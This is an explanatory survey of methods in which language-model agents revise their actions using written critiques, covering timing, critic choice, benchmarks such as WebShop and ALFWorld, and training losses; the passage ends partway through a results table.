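# Using natural-language critiques to revise language-model agent actions over several rounds

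## The parts of a critique-and-revise loop

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting in an environment, such as a web shop, a code repository or a simulated kitchen. It writes an action, reads the result, and repeats until the task ends or it reaches a step limit. In critique-and-revise methods, a model also writes down what is wrong with an action and what to do instead, and the agent revises. Two papers from 2023 set the pattern for later work. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had one model criticise and rewrite its own output. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues had an agent write notes on a failed run before it tried the task again. Researchers have since trained separate critics, trained agents on the critiques themselves, and begun to ask whether the benefits justify the added complexity.

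### Agent, environment, actor and critic

A task begins with a request. At each step the agent writes an *action*, such as a search query or a click, and the environment returns an *observation*, such as the page a click opens. The *history*, written *h*, is the request plus all the actions and observations so far. The action the agent proposes next is *a*. An *attempt* is one run at the task from its starting state to its end, and a *trajectory* is the full sequence of actions and observations in that run. At the end the environment assigns a *reward*, usually a number between 0 and 1.

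A critique-and-revise loop has an *actor*, which proposes and revises actions, and a *critic*, which judges them. They may be two different models or one model under two prompts. The critic reads the history, *h*, and the proposed action, *a*, and writes a *critique*, *c*. The actor then reads all three and writes a revised action, *a′*. One pass through proposal, critique and revised proposal is a *revision round*. If the critique comes before the action takes effect, only *a′* reaches the environment. In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested a design in which the history afterwards contains *a′* and its observation, but not the rejected proposal.

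Most agents in these experiments, with or without a critic, use a style that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced. Between actions, the model may write a *thought*, which is free text that stays in the history and informs later steps but does not change the environment or bring back an observation. Unlike a critique, a thought need not judge a proposed action. The usual *single-pass baseline* is a ReAct agent that runs once on each task, without critiques or retries.

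### One shopping task

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated store out of 1.18 million real Amazon products and collected 12,087 shopping requests from crowd workers. The agent can search or click buttons, and clicking "Buy" ends the attempt. The reward depends on how well the purchase fits the request:

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

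The type match lowers the reward when a product is plainly the wrong kind, no matter how many of its attributes fit. Yang and colleagues report the average of the partial rewards, whereas *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counts only purchases that satisfy every constraint. The two sets of WebShop figures are therefore not on the same scale.

One request in the ReAct experiments was for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips at under $50. Yao and colleagues printed two attempts at it. Both start with the same search and get the same three listings: a 100-pack of strawberry banana fruit crisps at $85, a variety pack of fruit snacks at $18.99, and a six-pack of freeze-dried banana crisps. The agent that acts without thoughts buys the strawberry banana crisps and receives a reward of 0.125.

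No critic took part in either run. Suppose that one had read the history and the proposed click before the click reached the store. Yang and colleagues have their critic assess an action's contribution to the task, its feasibility and its efficiency, then give a grade from "Excellent" to "Very Poor" and suggest a revision. A critique in that format might run as follows (the wording is constructed for this example):

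> Contribution: this listing is strawberry banana, not apple cinnamon, and it costs $85, over the $50 limit. Feasibility: the click is valid on this page. Efficiency: it uses a step on a product that can't match the request. Grade: Poor. Suggested revision: open the freeze-dried banana crisps and check whether they come in apple cinnamon and in a pack of sixteen.

Here *h* is the request, the search and the results page; *a* is the click on the strawberry banana crisps; *c* is the text above; and *a′* is a click on the banana crisps. The store's response to *a′* is on record because the agent that writes thoughts made the same click. The product page lists a price of $12.99, eleven flavours, including apple cinnamon, and three pack sizes, including a pack of sixteen. The agent selects apple cinnamon and the pack of sixteen, buys the crisps, and earns the full reward of 1.0.

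Two details of this example recur in larger experiments. First, the results page did not show the flavours or pack sizes, so a critic that saw only what the actor saw could only recommend checking them, whereas one with access to the right answer could have given definite advice. Second, just before buying, the successful agent wrote a thought that named the pack of six, then clicked on the pack of sixteen. A model's action can differ from what it writes about that action, and an actor can likewise read a sound critique and fail to act on it.

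### A number and a text about the same click

*Scalar feedback* is a single number or a yes/no verdict, with no explanation. For the click on the strawberry banana crisps, it might be 0.1 or "fail". The actor can infer that another action would probably be better, but not which one, or whether the problem is the flavour, the price or the pack size. Scalar feedback works best as a filter, where the actor proposes several candidate actions, a scoring model ranks them, and the actor takes the top one. If every candidate is bad, the filter still selects a bad action, whereas a critique can point to an action the actor never proposed.

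Shinn and colleagues call verbal feedback "more informative than scalar rewards", though how much more depends on what the feedback contains. Madaan and colleagues ask for feedback that is *actionable*, meaning that it contains a concrete step likely to improve the output, and *specific*, meaning that it identifies the phrases to change. Their method scored 43.2 with such feedback, 31.2 with generic remarks and 0 with no feedback when the task was to reverse the sentiment of a text. The scores differed much less when the task was to make code run faster, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively. Both tasks produce a single piece of text, with no environment that reacts to each step.

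Yang and colleagues compared scores with written critiques as feedback for agents. Their actor, the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged 12.65 points out of 100 over three environments when it worked alone. It averaged 23.64 when a scoring model guided its choice of actions, and 61.44 when a trained critic wrote critiques. The form of the feedback may not explain the whole gap between scores and critiques, because the two feedback models were also trained differently. The critic had learned from critiques that GPT-4o wrote with access to a correct solution. When the untrained actor wrote its own critiques, the average fell to 10.19, below the result with no feedback, so putting feedback into words was not enough to improve performance.

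Unlike a number, a written critique can also mix useful advice with useless advice, and the actor has to sort them out. One of the GPT-4o critiques in Yang and colleagues' training data, for a search for men's T-shirts, recommends "xx-large" in place of "XXL" and "price < 50.00" in place of "price: under 50". WebShop's search engine matches words against product titles, descriptions and options, so the size change may well help. The price change probably achieves nothing, because the index has no price field.

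More seriously, an explanation can disrupt an agent's work. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested agents paired with a failure-predicting critic on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages. When the critic predicted failure, the agent received either a stock warning or a short explanation tailored to the task and the suspect action.

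| What the agent received | Success with Qwen-3-8B | Success with MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no critic) | 57.0% | 64.0% |
| Stock warning | 49.7% | 36.7% |
| Written explanation | 54.0% | 24.7% |

The explanation partly reversed the drop in performance for one model and worsened it for the other, and both performed best without intervention. The agent's own model wrote these explanations, so the experiment did not test whether advice from a better-informed critic would help.

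### Rounds, attempts and training iterations

Papers in this field use the word "iteration" for three different things, sometimes within one chart.

Madaan and colleagues use "iteration" to mean a round of revision, in which the model criticises an output and rewrites it. The model can do this up to four times, with the earlier drafts kept in its context. Only the last draft counts, so four rounds are not four separate attempts at the task.

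Each of the "12 iterative learning steps" that Shinn and colleagues describe is a whole attempt at a task rather than a round of revision within one. Their agent attempted household chores in ALFWorld, a text simulation. After a failure, it wrote a reflection, the environment was reset, and the agent started again. Over 12 attempts, it solved 130 of 134 tasks. The agent relied on resets rather than repairing its mistakes mid-task, and a real purchase or a sent email can't be reset.

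Zeng and colleagues use "iteration" to mean a *training iteration*, one cycle of collecting trajectories and fine-tuning the model on them. A second cycle raised one small model, Gemma 4 E2B, from 65.3% to 72.1% on WebShop, with no critic present during the test. Unlike a revision round, which is repeated for each task, this training is done once by the developers, and the gain depends on changing the model's weights.

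Yang and colleagues plot Reflexion and repeated fine-tuning on the same "iteration" axis, but an iteration is another retry for Reflexion and a newly trained model for fine-tuning.

Repeated attempts also need their own measure of success. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so *pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt does. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. An agent that succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task has a pass@12 of nearly 99% on that task, even without a critic or any learning. Pass@k stays at zero on tasks the agent can never solve, so the average over many tasks levels off well below 99%.

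The 130 of 134 is a cumulative count, so it should be compared with pass@12, not pass@1. Shinn and colleagues gave their baseline the same resets without the reflections, and it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts, so retries alone do not explain the result. Pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. In *repeated sampling*, an agent makes several independent attempts, and a vote, a judge or a test has to select the one it submits.

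A pass@1 score is based on one submitted answer per problem, but the agent can do any amount of work before submitting it. Shinn and colleagues report 91% pass@1 on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, against 80% for GPT-4. Before submitting an answer, their agent tested its programs against unit tests it had written and reflected on the failures.

### What a higher score leaves open

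An agent that revises its actions uses more computation than the same agent in a single pass. Mirzaei (2026) calculates in *Sample More, Reflect Less* that producing a single answer with one draft and three rounds of critique and rewriting takes seven model calls instead of one. For an agent, the extra calls recur at every step. In Yang and colleagues' design, the actor proposes five candidate actions, the critic writes a critique of each, and the actor then writes the action it will take, which makes eleven pieces of generated text for every action that reaches the environment.

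Extra computation tends to raise accuracy whatever the model uses it for, so a gain over the single-pass baseline may come from useful critiques or only from the additional sampling. Mirzaei notes that the seven calls could instead have gone to seven independent attempts, with the most common answer as the result. A *compute-matched comparison* gives the critique method and such an alternative the same measured budget. Evaluations of any critique-and-revise method should test whether it still performs better under that condition.

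## Choosing the point at which the agent revises

A critique can arrive before an action takes effect, after the environment returns a result, or between attempts. This timing affects the resources a revision round requires and the kind of mistake it can repair. A later critique is based on more evidence, but the agent then needs a way to undo its mistake or start again.

### Before the action takes effect

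1. The actor and the critic complete one revision round, with only the history so far as evidence.
2. For a further round, the revised action becomes the new proposal.
3. The agent sends the final version to the environment.

If the agent revises an action before executing it, the environment needs no undo, reset or success signal. A critique can prevent an irreversible mistake only at this point. One round of critique and revision adds two model calls to each step where the agent uses it. Afterwards, only the final action and its result have to stay in the history.

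The loop goes back to *Self-Refine*, in which Madaan and colleagues gave one model three prompts: one to write a draft, one to give feedback on it and one to refine it. If M is the model, x the task and yₜ the draft after t rounds, then:

feedbackₜ = M(feedback prompt, x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(refinement prompt, x, y₀, feedback₀, …, yₜ, feedbackₜ)

The loop ends after a set number of rounds or when the feedback contains a signal to stop. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the same rule for agents in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, replacing the task with the history and the draft with an action. They found that one round was enough when they used the revised actions as training targets.

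*Self-Refine* raised scores by about 20 points on average over seven tasks, none of which had an environment. On mathematics the gain was at most 0.2 points, because the model rarely detected its own errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. The gain rose to more than 5 points when the model received outside feedback on whether its answer was wrong.

*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) introduces *recursive criticism and improvement*, a method in which an agent that clicks and types revises its output at three points. The method was tested on MiniWoB++, a collection of small simulated web tasks. The model first writes a plan, criticises it in words and rewrites it, and one pass was enough for most tasks. At each step it then proposes an action and revises it to fit the current page, so that "click on the email from Bob"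 becomes a click on a particular element. Finally, it rewrites the action until the computer can execute it, with a limit of three tries. In these last two stages the model writes no critique and rewrites the action directly, using a prompt that describes what to consider.

Across 55 tasks, the agent's average success rate was 37 points above the best supervised-learning results and 27 points above the best reinforcement-learning results. The agent needed only two or three demonstrations per task. Success fell when Kim and colleagues removed any of the three stages, but their test of the planning stage removed the plan along with its critique, so it doesn't isolate the critique's contribution.

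Kim and colleagues' experiments on reasoning questions show how much the loop can depend on outside information. The researchers stopped the revisions as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one. Without that check, the model criticized correct answers. Accuracy then matched that of the model without critiques on half of the benchmarks and was lower on the others.

A critic can also review a whole plan instead of each action, which takes far fewer calls. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks its plan against a list of common planning errors before it acts. To make the list, they ran an agent three times on each of a set of unrelated questions, had a model compare the successes with the failures, and merged the explanations into three types of error: failing to verify every constraint, choosing an ineffective tool, and reading content too superficially.

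They tested the agent on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web browsing and other tools. With GPT-4.1 as the model, it solved the following shares of 165 tasks:

| Version of the agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No reflection | 46.06% |
| With Reflexion | 49.70% |
| With Self-Refine | 49.70% |
| PreFlect without the list of errors | 50.30% |
| PreFlect without replanning during the task | 51.52% |
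| Full PreFlect | 58.18% |

The full version cost $54.48 to run, compared with $46.31 for the agent without reflection. Removing either the list of past errors or the agent's ability to change its plan in response to what it found eliminated more than half of the full version's gain.

In one GAIA task, the agent spent 14 steps looking for a personal website that no longer existed, then planned to retrieve archived images of it. The critique pointed out that the agent's page-reading tool couldn't fetch images, so the agent planned to read the archived page's source text instead, which led to the answer. The critique kept the agent from wasting more steps on a bad plan, but the need for a new plan became clear only after the earlier failures.

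### After the result is visible

A critic that judges an action before execution has to predict what the action will do. For agents that operate a screen, *VisCritic* (2026) supports judging actions either before or after execution. Judging an action beforehand requires another model to predict the next screen, so the recommended default is to wait until the action has run and compare the real screens from before and after it.

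1. The agent saves a checkpoint, which contains the state of the environment and the history so far.
2. It executes the action, and the environment returns an observation.
3. The critic reads the history, the action and the observation, and either accepts the result or writes a critique.
4. If there is a critique, the agent restores a checkpoint from before the mistake. Where the environment has no undo, it carries on from the current state.
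5. The actor reads the critique and chooses another action.

Whether step 4 can work depends on the action. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, distinguish four cases:

- **No effect on the world:** reading a file or fetching a web page leaves nothing to undo.
- **Reversible:** deleting a newly created file restores the earlier state exactly.
- **Compensable:** the agent can send a correction after a mistaken email or cancel a ticket for a fee, but can't restore the earlier state.
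- **Irreversible:** a settled payment or the deletion of unique data without a backup has no acceptable remedy.

Zhai and colleagues studied users who change their instructions mid-task, but the same limits apply to late critiques. An agent can always cut its context back to an earlier point, but it can only partly undo the changes it has made to the outside world.

On a website, an agent may not be able to undo an action exactly. *Devil's Advocate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites. In one task, the agent had to find a picture frame among several past orders. Before opening an order, it noted the others as alternatives. If the order didn't contain the frame, the agent returned to the saved web address and tried the next one. The page might have changed in the meantime, so the model had to match the earlier button to one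 on the new page. Returning to an address also doesn't cancel a form the agent has already submitted.

The agent succeeded on 23.5% of the tasks, 3.5 percentage points more than earlier methods that likewise used no worked examples. It also revised its whole plan when it ran out of alternatives, so the result doesn't show how much going back helped by itself.

A more complete rollback restores the agent's context and the environment together, as in *AgentRewind* (2026). The agent then has to remember why it went back without treating the abandoned actions as if they were still in effect. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate memory that survives the restoration. It holds the goal, reusable facts about the environment, the progress of earlier tries and the reasons for the latest failure, but nothing about the agent's current state. Suppose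 an agent finds a key in a drawer, takes it, and later rolls back to a point before it opened the drawer. It should still remember where it found the key, but not that it has the key, because the rollback put the key back. The method raised average success by up to 6.57 points on three benchmarks.

Each review requires a critic call. After a rejection, the agent must also generate a new proposal and repeat any sound actions that it undid along with the mistake. Without a rollback, the failed action and its result stay in the history, and Wang, Cao and colleagues argue that this can interfere with later decisions.

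An action's immediate result can also mislead the critic. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that puts an object in a cupboard and only later finds that it has blocked the one space large enough for another object. The paper's agent reconsidered earlier actions at milestones, such as leaving a room, and used the new judgements to update its models' weights during the task. It completed 33.7% of simulated household tasks, compared with 15.6% when it learned from immediate critiques after every step. Learning after every step also took about four times the computation.

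The same experiments tested judging actions before and after taking them, both separately and together. The success rate was 12.52% when the agent only scored candidate actions in advance, 11.45% when it only learned from results, 10.40% when it did neither, and 33.65% when it did both. The large joint gain makes sense because the results trained the model that did the scoring. The gain is weaker evidence that combining the two would help agents that only add critiques to their context, since their weights don't change.

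### Between attempts

Shinn and colleagues moved the critique to the end of the attempt. Their method, Reflexion, works as follows:

1. The actor attempts the task from start to finish, with any earlier reflections in its prompt.
2. An evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded.
3. After a failure, a model reads the trajectory, the verdict and the stored reflections, and writes what went wrong and what to do next time.
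4. The agent adds this reflection to its memory, which usually holds between one and three.
5. The environment returns to its starting state, and the actor tries again.

The critic can trace a late failure back to an early mistake because it has the whole trajectory. The agent needs a full reset and some way to recognise failure. In ALFWorld, one round requires a reflection and a new attempt of up to about 30 actions.

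ALFWorld reports only whether a task is complete, so Shinn and colleagues added a simple rule for detecting failure. The rule counted an attempt as failed if the agent repeated the same action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. With this rule, Reflexion finished 22 percentage points above the baseline after 12 attempts. The baseline had the same number of attempts but used no compute on reflections, a difference that later equal-budget tests address.

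In one task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where there was also a lamp, then went to desk 2 and tried and failed to use a lamp there. In its reflection, the agent concluded that it should have found the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. In the second attempt, it went to desk 1, again took the mug first, and turned on the lamp. Its conclusion about the order of the steps made no visible difference. Knowing the lamp's location did help, but only because the reset had put everything back in the same place.

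Writing a reflection can help an agent more than just remembering its last attempt. Shinn and colleagues tested this on HotPotQA questions for which the model already had the relevant passages. An agent that kept its last trajectory in memory scored 8 points higher when it also wrote a reflection. To decide when to retry, however, both versions relied on a check against the correct answer, which an agent in ordinary use wouldn't have.

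In an experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems, reflection helped only when the agent also used its own tests. GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems in a single pass. Reflection without tests lowered this to 52%, because the model couldn't tell which programs were already correct and made harmful edits. Tests without reflection left it at 60%, and using both raised it to 68%. The drop and the gain from the single-pass result were each only four problems.

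Unreliable tests can cancel the benefit of revision, because the agent stops too early when a wrong program passes. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The agent's final score on MBPP was 77.1%, below the 80.1% that GPT-4 achieved without Reflexion.

Reflexion also failed to improve results in WebShop, where Shinn and colleagues ran it on 100 shopping requests and stopped after four attempts because the results weren't improving and the reflections weren't helpful. They concluded that the method struggles with tasks that demand varied exploration. In ALFWorld, the observations show the agent which actions are possible. In WebShop, the agent has to write a precise search query, and the shop's search engine may return poor results for an ambiguous one. HotPotQA also requires searching,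 but exact wording matters less there because Wikipedia covers such a wide range of topics. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing different benchmarks, not from an experiment that changed only the search engine.

### From one task to the next

An agent often can't repeat a task. A chess opponent won't replay the same moves, and a failed recipe may use up the ingredients. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) therefore apply lessons from one set of tasks to other tasks of the same type.

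Their critic, the *reflector*, reads the actor's current *system prompt*, the instructions that the actor follows on every task. It also reads the full trajectories of three or five attempts at different tasks, each with its reward and whether it succeeded. It then writes an analysis and a complete new system prompt. The actor uses this prompt on a new batch of tasks, attempting each once, and the cycle repeats. Only the prompt carries over, so a lesson has to be general enough to help with tasks the reflector hasn't seen.

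Shalev and colleagues also trained the reflector by reinforcement learning, leaving the actor's weights unchanged. The reflector wrote several candidate prompts for a batch, the actor repeated that batch under each one, and training made the prompts with higher rewards more likely. This repetition means that training requires resets, although the finished system doesn't need to repeat a task.

They tested the reflectors on types of task not used in training. The reflector and the actor were both versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The results below are for batches of three attempts. MiniHack is a set of small grid-world games.

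| Task type | Initial prompt | Untrained reflector | Trained reflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: cool an object and put it away | 13.3% | 42.4% | 49.2% |
| ALFWorld: find and place two objects | 27.7% | 34.6% | 42.5% |
| MiniHack: read an item | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.4% |
| MiniHack: zap a wand | 10.4% | 18.8% | 14.1% |

On the cooling task, most of the improvement came without training the reflector. The reflector's prompts could supply a simple missing fact, such as that the actor should look for a fridge. Training also helped on most of the other task types, but not on the wand task at this batch size.

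The gains over the initial prompt are probably somewhat inflated, because Shalev and colleagues chose the best of the ten new prompts from each run and reported its score on the same validation tasks they had used to choose it. The comparison between the two reflectors is fairer, because the best of ten prompts was reported for both. An agent in ordinary use might not have a fixed set of validation tasks, and would then need another way to decide which prompt to keep.

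### Matching the task to the place of revision

One task can call for revision at more than one point. A shopping agent can try a search, look at the results and go back, but it needs a critique of the purchase before it clicks "Buy".

| Property of the task | Where to revise | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An action is irreversible, such as a settled payment | Before that action | The critic has to predict the result |
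| An action is compensable, such as sending an email | Before that action, with a repair afterwards if necessary | The repair has a cost and doesn't restore the earlier state |
| Actions have no lasting effect or an exact undo, and mistakes show up quickly | After the action | The agent must discard beliefs that the undo has made false |
| The whole task can be reset, and success is observable | Between attempts | Every round costs a full attempt |
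| The whole task can be reset, but success isn't observable | Before or after single actions; between attempts only with a substitute signal, such as tests | A wrong signal can spoil correct work or end the search too early |
| The task can't be repeated, but similar tasks follow and their success is observable | Between tasks, by rewriting the actor's standing instructions | The lessons must be general, and choosing the best instructions takes further tasks |

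## Choosing who writes the critique and what it says

A critique can come from the actor itself, a stronger general model, a model that reads a tool's output, or a model trained as a critic. Its value depends largely on whether it contains something the actor didn't know or notice when choosing its action.

### The actor as its own critic

Kim and colleagues' experiments on reasoning questions showed that self-critique looks better than it is when the loop stops as soon as the answer is right. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated several early experiments with and without this stopping rule, for up to two rounds of critique. In the version without it, which they call *intrinsic self-correction*, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

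| Model and benchmark | First answer | With the right-answer check | Without it, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

With the check, accuracy can't fall, because the model never replaces a correct answer. The model also gets more tries at the questions it got wrong. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, so a model that guessed at random among the options it hadn't yet tried would improve from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds. GPT-3.5's 89.7% is therefore weak evidence that its critiques were any good.

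Without the check, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to spoil a correct one than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge their own reasoning. They tried three wordings of the review request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and none raised accuracy. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, using nine responses in total, reached 83.0% on GSM8K, below the 88.2% from a simple vote among nine independent responses.

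A critique can also appear useful because it supplies an instruction that the first prompt left out. One task in *Self-Refine* was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them. When Huang and colleagues reran it with GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added the missing instruction to the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. For agents too, a rule that holds at every step belongs in the actor's own instructions, where it requires no critic calls.

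Those models are now old, and the tasks had no environment. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, reports more success with reliable external feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning. For agents without either, recent results are mixed. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) let an actor request up to three critiques per attempt. With the small model Qwen3-4B as both actor and critic, success on ALFWorld's household tasks fell from 23.79% to 20.24%. On MuSiQue, whose questions each require two to four linked facts, it rose from 21.56% to 23.25% when the agent searched 20 supplied passages, and from 10.38% to 16.06% when it searched Wikipedia.

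Kimi K3, a much more capable model, fell from 38.56% to 30.19% on MuSiQue with supplied passages when it wrote its own critiques. Bad advice may not explain the whole drop, because the critiques took up room in a context of only 8,192 tokens and the scoring required the exact wording of a reference answer, apart from case, punctuation and articles. But the same limits applied when Kimi K3 worked without a critic and when a better critic helped it.

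### Evidence from tools

A model that can't judge its answer from memory may be able to check it. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, gave the reviewing model a search engine, a code interpreter or a toxicity scorer, depending on the task. For questions, the loop ran as follows:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. It writes search queries to test whether the answer is plausible and true, and reads what comes back.
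3. It writes a critique based on those results.
4. It rewrites the answer, for at most three rounds, and stops early if the answer no longer changes.

The model still writes the critique, using evidence supplied by the tool. To find out what the evidence added, Gou and colleagues ran the same loop without the search engine, so the model had to make up the evidence itself. The ChatGPT scores below are F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer.

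| Benchmark | First answer | Critique without search | Critique with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
| TriviaQA | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| HotpotQA | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 |

Search accounts for most of the gain, but the first answers came from a model that couldn't search, and most agents already can. Gou and colleagues also applied the loop to answers from a ReAct agent that used the same search engine. Its score rose from 64.8 to 72.2 on AmbigNQ and from 69.8 to 81.8 on TriviaQA, and fell from 50.2 to 50.0 on HotpotQA. The TriviaQA gain is less impressive than it looks, because the ReAct agent started well below the model that answered from memory.

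The interpreter contributed less. When it supplied error messages and the program's result, the loop raised ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K from 72.5% to 78.2%, but the same loop without the interpreter reached 77.0%. A program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem, so this evidence often misses the important mistake. Tests of the required behaviour are more informative, which fits the earlier finding that Reflexion helped on hard Rust problems only when the agent could run tests.

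Gou and colleagues measured how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt scored above 50% for toxicity. Critiques based on the toxicity scorer cut this rate from 19.2% to 4.0% for ChatGPT, while critiques without it raised the rate to 22.3%. However, they used the same scorer to grade the final text, so the model may partly have learned to avoid what that scorer detects. An agent's final evaluation should use a check that the critic didn't have.

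For web pages, the critic can work from the visual result. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* reports that critiques by a vision-language model produced significantly better frontend code than a single pass, which uses less compute.

### A stronger general model

Another option is to prompt a more capable model to review the actor's work. Polezhaev and colleagues compared Kimi K3 in this role with an ordinary Qwen3-4B and one they had trained as a critic. The table shows success rates in per cent. The last two rows are from τ³-bench, which simulates customer service under company rules. For those rows, Qwen3-4B was trained as a critic only on MuSiQue with Wikipedia search.

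| Actor and task | No critic | Qwen3-4B critic | Kimi K3 critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue (supplied passages) | 21.56 | 23.25 | 29.13 | 46.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue (Wikipedia) | 10.38 | 16.06 | 19.19 | 21.13 |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 23.79 | 20.24 | 30.22 | 49.72 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MuSiQue (supplied passages) | 46.63 | 45.31 | 41.13 | 55.94 |
| Kimi K3, MuSiQue (supplied passages) | 38.56 | 34.44 | 30.19 | 51.00 |
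| Qwen3.8-27B, τ³ Retail | 50.31 | 53.75 | 59.69 | 58.12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, τ³ Airline | 74.38 | 74.38 | 62.50 | 78.12 |

Kimi K3's advice helped the small actor on all three of its tasks. It made Qwen3.8-27B less successful on MuSiQue and the airline tasks, but more successful on the retail tasks. Kimi K3 is the more capable model in general, but it did worse than Qwen3.8-27B on MuSiQue when each worked alone. Developers should therefore compare the actor and the proposed critic on the task itself. The τ³ figures are rough because they come from only 40 retail and 20 airline tasks.

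When the critic is better at the task than the actor, it may be simpler to let the critic do the task itself. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's critiques raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score across three environments from 12.65 to 32.28, but GPT-4o scored 45.46 when it acted alone. A strong critic is easier to justify if the actor consults it only occasionally, or if the actor has to be a particular model because of cost or privacy.

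### How Critique-Guided Improvement works

The most detailed test of a trained critic for agents is Critique-Guided Improvement (Yang et al., NeurIPS 2025). At every step, the critic comments on each of five candidate actions, and the actor then writes an action that may differ from all five.

Each critique follows a fixed format. It covers the action's contribution, feasibility and efficiency, then gives a grade and, if the action could be improved, a suggested revision. Both useful exploration and direct progress count as contribution, and an action counts as feasible if it is on the environment's list of valid actions.

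The critic learned to write these critiques by imitation:

1. GPT-4o reads the history, a proposed action and an expert's complete solution to the task.
2. It writes a critique in the fixed format. Its prompt includes the instruction "do not explicitly mention it in your critique", where "it" is the expert's solution.
3. The actor revises its action and carries on with the task.
4. If the attempt earns the full reward, the researchers keep its critiques.
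5. They fine-tune a separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 32,000 of these critiques.

For a critic with weights φ, the training loss is:

L_critic(φ) = −E[log π_φ(c | h, a)]

Here π_φ(c | h, a) is the probability that the critic assigns to GPT-4o's critique, *c*, given the history, *h*, and the proposed action, *a*. GPT-4o's critique drew on the expert's solution, but the critic doesn't receive that solution as input. To reproduce the critique, it has to learn what good solutions to such tasks look like.

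An actor may ignore sound advice or misapply it, so Yang and colleagues also trained the actor, over three iterations. In each iteration, the latest actor attempts the training tasks with the critic's help, and the researchers keep only the attempts that earn the full reward. They use these attempts both as complete trajectories without the critiques and as separate steps that pair the history and critiques with the revised action. They then fine-tune the original Llama model on this data, along with expert trajectories and general conversations. They start from the original model each time, instead of the previous actor, to prevent overfitting. The number of successful trajectories grew from 472 in the first iteration to 877 in the third, and the number of critique-action pairs from 3,550 to 6,264.

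The loss for an actor with weights θ has three terms:

L_actor(θ) = −β E[log π_θ(τ | x)] − β E[log π_θ(a′ | h, c)] − (1 − β) E[log π_θ(y | z)]

- In the first term, *x* is a task and τ is a successful or expert trajectory. This term teaches the actor to solve tasks without critiques.
- In the second, *a′* is the revised action, and *c* stands for the critiques that led to it. This term teaches the actor to act on advice.
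- In the third, *z* is a general request and *y* its reply. This term helps the actor keep its general abilities.

The weight β, between 0 and 1, balances the agent tasks against the general conversations. Yang and colleagues omit the minus sign that each loss needs if training is to minimise it.

### Results of Critique-Guided Improvement

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 200 tasks from WebShop, 200 from ScienceWorld and 100 from TextCraft. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of elementary science experiments, and in TextCraft the agent crafts Minecraft items from recipes. The WebShop and ScienceWorld figures are average scores out of 100, and the TextCraft figures are success rates. The scoring model was trained to rate how well an action matched an expert's.

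| Actor | Feedback | WebShop | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 13.49 | 14.48 | 10.00 | 12.65 |
| Untrained | Self-critique | 1.50 | 10.06 | 19.00 | 10.19 |
| Untrained | Scoring model | 30.41 | 19.52 | 21.00 | 23.64 |
| Untrained | GPT-4o | 17.78 | 33.06 | 46.00 | 32.28 |
| Untrained | Trained critic | 56.80 | 68.51 | 59.00 | 61.44 |
| Fine-tuned on expert data | None | 76.12 | 32.85 | 46.00 | 51.66 |
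| Fine-tuned on expert data | Self-critique | 50.18 | 31.22 | 21.00 | 34.13 |
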